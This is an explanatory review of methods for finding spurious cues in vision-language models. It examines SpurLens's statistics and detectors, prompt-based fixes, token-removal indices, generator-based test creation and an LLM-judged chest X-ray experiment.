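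All five models are small. An appendix adds results on Hard ImageNet for a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its recognition gaps include 22.7 points for a gymnast's horizontal bar (with a foam pit as the cue), 15.3 for a keyboard's space bar (with a printer) and 13.3 for a dog sled (with snow). These gaps suggest that the problem isn't limited to the small models of 2024, though each gap is the largest of several candidates.

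### How much of the gap comes from choosing the largest?

*SpurLens* chooses the largest gap from up to 32 cues, so its figures would be above zero even for a model that ignored every cue. If you sort photographs at random, the top and bottom groups still differ a little, and the largest difference from many such sorts will look like an effect.

We can estimate by how much. On COCO, $K$ is 100 and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averages about 78% over the two groups. For a random ranking, the standard error of the gap is

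$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.78\times 0.22}{100}}\approx 0.059,$$

or 5.9 points. The largest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, which is 10.4 points here. The researchers ran this experiment, taking the largest gap from 16 random rankings and averaging over 16 repetitions, and got 10.6. Their results for recognition were:

| Model | Hard ImageNet, *SpurLens* | Hard ImageNet, human-labelled ranking | Hard ImageNet, best of 16 random | COCO, *SpurLens* | COCO, best of 16 random |
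|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

All the figures are in percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's 20.4 on COCO is the drop from 88.0% to 67.6%, and random sorting produces a drop about half as large. Subtracting the random figure would overcorrect when one cue has a far stronger effect than the others, because choosing the largest gap then adds little. Where the two figures are nearly equal, as for Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, there is little evidence of any effect. Sixteen random rankings may also be too few for a fair comparison. With 32, the expected gap from chance alone would be about 12 points on COCO, though different cues often pick out the same photographs, which lowers the effective number of rankings.

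The researchers present these results as evidence that *SpurLens* is more effective than past work, because its gaps exceed those from the original Hard ImageNet ranking, which relied on neural features and crowd labels. But the comparison favours *SpurLens*, because the human-labelled ranking gets only one attempt per class. A single random ranking would have an average gap of zero, so the human-labelled ranking's 6.3 points for GPT-4o-mini need no correction, even though the best of 16 random rankings scores 9.1. A fair test would choose the cue using half of the photographs and measure its gap on the other half.

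False reports are less open to this objection. GPT-4o-mini wrongly answers "yes" for about 0.3% of random ImageNet photographs, so a random group of 50 will usually contain no false reports, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 5 points.

### Does the detector find the right photographs?

People checked OWLv2 by looking at the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs for one cue in each of 20 COCO and 25 ImageNet classes. They agreed with the detector 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. Agreement was lower for the highest-ranked photographs (89% on COCO and 84% on ImageNet) than for the lowest-ranked ones (96% and 95%). People didn't see the cue in about one in six of the ImageNet photographs where OWLv2 was most confident.

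The gaps are calculated from the top 50 or 100 photographs, but the check covered only the top ten. Further down the list, the detector is less confident and probably wrong more often. These errors would usually make a real gap look smaller by mixing photographs with and without the cue.

In a second check, people labelled the cue in every photograph used for 20 pairs of objects and cues from COCO, this time with $K$ set to 50. Gaps recalculated from their labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the originals. This is reassuring about the detector, but the two sets of gaps could hardly have differed much, because they were based on the same photographs and model answers, and people and the detector agreed about most of the photographs.

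The researchers chose OWLv2 as the object detector after looking at examples. Of the alternatives, Grounding DINO often drew boxes with high confidence around objects that weren't there, and YOLO World missed many objects. The researchers accept that a detector may have spurious biases too. If OWLv2 tended to detect a goalie's stick wherever there was an ice rink, *SpurLens* would attribute an effect of the ice to the stick. An appendix also mentions a manual review of the detector's results for Hard ImageNet, so people did some checking, although the paper describes the method as needing no human supervision.

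### Does the cue cause the gap?

Some of the reported cues suggest that object size could explain the gaps. The strongest cue for recognising dogs in COCO was a collar, with a gap of 28.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. For ties it was a pocket square or a lapel pin, and for refrigerators a magnet. A detector can find such small items only when the photograph shows the object large and close. A dog with a visible collar is probably in the foreground, and many of the dogs at the bottom of the ranking may be small and far away. A model that misses small dogs could therefore have a large "collar gap" without using collars at all.

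Neither human check can rule this out, since people will also see more collars in close-ups. The random baseline can't either, because a random ranking doesn't sort dogs by size. COCO's outlines give the size of each object, so researchers could compare photographs with and without a collar where the dogs appear the same size. This problem doesn't affect the false-report gap, which uses photographs with no dog.

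The false-report gap has a different weakness, because the object may be present in photographs assumed to lack it. For ImageNet, the researchers treated 5,000 random photographs from other classes as free of the object, but Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class. Unlabelled objects will also be most common in images that contain the cue, since a beach scene is more likely than a kitchen to contain a bikini. A correct "yes" would then count as a false report and widen the gap. The researchers dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this part of the COCO test because the dataset's labels often missed them.

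Some cases would be doubtful even with complete labels. For example, LLaVA's largest false-report gap, 83 points, was for "potted plant" with a vase as the cue, but many people would call a plant in a vase a potted plant.

*SpurLens* also reports a test that avoids most of these problems. It uses the photographs in Spurious ImageNet, each of which two people had confirmed shows a cue without the object, and it doesn't involve picking the largest gap. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 3.2% of these photographs, compared with 0.3% of random ImageNet photographs. The rates were 9.5% and 1.1% for Qwen2-VL, 11.0% and 2.1% for Llama 3.2, and 12.5% and 2.2% for LLaVA. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the Spurious ImageNet photographs because they had fooled older classifiers, so the set is unusually difficult. Still, this test is the best evidence in *SpurLens* that cues alone can make multimodal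 models report objects that aren't there.

### How well does GPT-4 judge what is spurious?

Both human studies test the detector, but neither tests whether people agree with GPT-4 about which cues are spurious. For ImageNet, crowd workers made that judgment.

The published list of cues contains some clear mistakes. "Vegetable" passed the filters as a spurious cue for "carrot", and had the largest recognition gap for every model. A carrot is a vegetable, so when OWLv2 finds a "vegetable" it may have found the carrot itself. "Turbine" passed for "airplane", though an airplane's turbines are inside its engines. Mushrooms, onions and olives appear as cues for "pizza", but it is debatable whether a topping is part of the pizza. Crowd workers also struggled with borderline questions of this kind.

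Other mistakes remove cues that should stay. A worked example in one of the later filter questions treats "train" and "railroad" as inseparable, which leads GPT-4 to discard the railway as a cue for trains. But tracks are often empty, and a model that predicts a train whenever tracks appear has the kind of shortcut the method is meant to find. Another filter removes cues that nearly always accompany the object, even though those cues can create the strongest shortcuts. It is there because no gap can be measured without enough photographs that lack the cue.

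Given the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B proposed many of the same cues as GPT-4. Between 42% and 52% of their cues were nearly identical in meaning to one of GPT-4's, and 62% to 69% were at least closely related. But language models can produce similar proposals and still miss the same cues, because they all draw on general knowledge of which things appear together. That knowledge links howler monkeys with branches, but it is unlikely to suggest the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton images, which depends on where the photographs came from.

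### Can a warning in the prompt help?

If a language model can name the misleading cue, it might help to tell the multimodal model about it. The researchers tried five changes to the prompt on Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA, measuring recognition on Hard ImageNet and false reports on Spurious ImageNet:

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 91.9% / 9.5% | 84.7% / 11.0% | 85.2% / 12.5% |
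| Majority vote over three wordings | 92.4% / 8.6% | 87.0% / 7.5% | 86.4% / 11.0% |
| Describe all objects, beware of the background | 89.3% / 16.4% | 87.0% / 15.1% | 91.2% / 24.6% |
| Describe the picture first, then answer | 82.3% / 4.0% | 84.4% / 7.6% | 72.0% / 5.6% |
| List of possible misleading cues | 85.9% / 5.5% | 63.2% / 4.8% | 81.2% / 11.1% |
| Name of the strongest cue | 88.9% / 4.8% | 85.6% / 10.3% | 82.7% / 9.5% |

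In each cell, the first figure is the share of objects recognised when the cue is absent, and the second is the share of false reports when it is present. Warning the models about misleading backgrounds increased false reports in all three. Asking for a description first cut false reports by more than half in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, but both models then missed many more real objects. These prompts seem mainly to change how readily a model answers "yes". Only the majority vote improved both figures for every model, and its effects were mostly small.

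The researchers conclude that prompting can't fix the problem. That is a fair summary for the three models they tested, all from 2024, but the experiment didn't include Qwen-3.5-9B or GPT-4o-mini. Prompting also helped in one case. Naming the strongest cue halved Qwen2-VL's false reports, though it lowered recognition by three points.

Part of the bias may come from the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers before the language model processes it. Simple classifiers trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's encoder had an average recognition gap of 8.2 points on Hard ImageNet, somewhat larger than the whole model's. But the gaps for individual classes correlated only weakly between these classifiers and the whole model (0.25), so the encoder can't be the full explanation.

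### Removing patches instead of painting over them

Multimodal models and vision transformers turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a token, so researchers can also remove an object by leaving out the tokens that cover it. This avoids leaving a grey or black hole. *SpurLens* did this with hand-drawn outlines from Hard ImageNet. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 50.2% of pictures with a strong cue and 37.2% of those with a weak one. Painting the object black gave 53.1% and 35.7%, so the hole itself doesn't seem to matter much. However, the positions of the missing tokens could reveal the object's rough shape. Qwen2-VL also reported objects in 6.6% of completely black images, so false reports can occur without a visual cue.

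Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the same operation to find cues that nobody has named. They take a picture that a vision transformer classifies correctly and remove its 196 tokens one at a time. The influence of a token is the drop in the probability of the correct class. If "otter" falls from 90% to 87% when one patch of water is missing, that patch has an influence of 0.03. They then compare the average influence outside the object's bounding box with the average inside it:

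$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean influence outside the box}}{\text{mean influence inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 means patches outside the box mattered more on average. A second index, M-TSI, compares only the most influential patch inside the box with the most influential one outside it, which suits small cues such as watermarks. Kang and colleagues found that the training method strongly affected these scores even when the network design stayed the same.

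This procedure treats everything outside a bounding box as spurious, and people usually have to draw the box. Water inside the box counts as part of the otter, and if the box surrounds only one of two otters, the other counts as spurious. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that spans many patches. If 100 patches show water and the network needs only a few of them, removing any single one will change almost nothing. Kang and colleagues note that their measure leaves out such interactions between patches.

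### Starting from the model's mistakes

A word list is limited to what a language model generates. Augustin and colleagues started from cases where a model reported objects that were absent, so their search could find unexpected associations, such as beads with leopards. But this method does not detect when a model fails to recognise an object that is present, and people still had to check that the reported objects were really absent.

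Two question-answering benchmarks provide fixed tests instead. *MM-SpuBench* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) draws its pictures from open image datasets, according to *SpurLens*. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) contains 124 validated patterns of misleading cues and tests 15 vision-language models. Even the best model often relied on these cues. Further training on artificial examples improved the models even on patterns they hadn't seen, but lowered their overall performance. A fixed set gives every model the same questions, which makes comparisons easier than with *SpurLens*, but it can't reveal shortcuts it doesn't cover in a new model.

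Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, instead change one feature of a picture and watch the classifier's response. Their pictures come from StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a single visible attribute. Their program first estimates which settings most affect the classifier's logit for its target class. It changes these one at a time and keeps those for which

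$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau,$$

where $F_t$ is the logit, $x$ and $x'$ are the pictures before and after the change, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A vision-language model then judges whether the changed feature is relevant to the task. If it is irrelevant and still moved the logit, the program labels it spurious.

For example, changing a person's eyebrows or expression lowered a glasses classifier's confidence and sometimes flipped its answer. Because only one of the generator's settings changes, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between different photographs. But the settings aren't perfectly separate, and a change to the glasses may also alter the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues count such a mixed change as relevant, which avoids wrongly calling a cue spurious but will miss some spurious cues. The method also needs a generator trained on the right kind of picture, and it can't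 vary anything the generator doesn't draw.

### A language model as judge of X-ray features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment much closer to the original crowd study. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest tube and no other patient did, so the classifier could fit the training labels by detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

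They used a sparse autoencoder to propose cues. It describes each region of an X-ray with a few active features out of 12,288. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients. Claude Opus 5.5 rated each of these from 0 to 10 after seeing the five X-rays with the strongest response, with the responding regions highlighted. The crowd workers had judged ImageNet's neural features from almost the same display.

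The researchers tried two prompts. One explained that chest tubes were the problem and asked how clearly each feature marked a tube or line. The other didn't mention chest tubes and asked only whether the feature was something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. With a cut-off of 8, the first prompt kept 24 features and the second kept 38, including electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Only 18 features were on both lists, so a quarter of those the first prompt identified as tubes fell below the cut-off with the second, even though a tube isn't evidence of a collapsed lung. The wording of the question affected the verdicts, as it had in the crowd study.

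Fel and colleagues then used the chosen features to find directions in the image encoder's output that correspond to the cues, and penalised the classifier for depending on them. They measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, made up of patients with and without the disease, each with and without a tube. Ordinary training scored 33.3%, and training on balanced groups scored 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty based on Claude's ratings matched or exceeded balanced training. Each group had only 25 test patients, so a score of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, and small advantages over balanced training are weak evidence that the penalty works better.

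Claude received no tube labels, but the experiment still used them. The researchers computed the directions from 600 X-rays balanced by disease and tube, and chose the penalty's settings on validation patients grouped by the same two factors. If nobody at a hospital suspected the tube, neither set would exist. An automatic detector produced the tube labels.

The researchers also computed a tube direction directly from those labels, which provides one check on Claude's ratings. The eight directions derived from the ratings captured 0.98 of the tube direction's length, while eight random directions in the same 768-dimensional space would capture about 0.10. The ratings therefore did identify the tube feature, but they may have been less accurate for the other features, and Fel and colleagues report no comparison with radiologists.

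The human votes on all 5,000 ImageNet class-feature pairs are public, so a multimodal model could be compared with people on the same images and heatmaps. Agreement with the majority vote wouldn't be enough, because about 87% of the pairs are core, and a model that always answered "core" would agree that often. The comparison would have to count spurious and core pairs separately, and experts would have to decide the cases where the model and the crowd disagreed.
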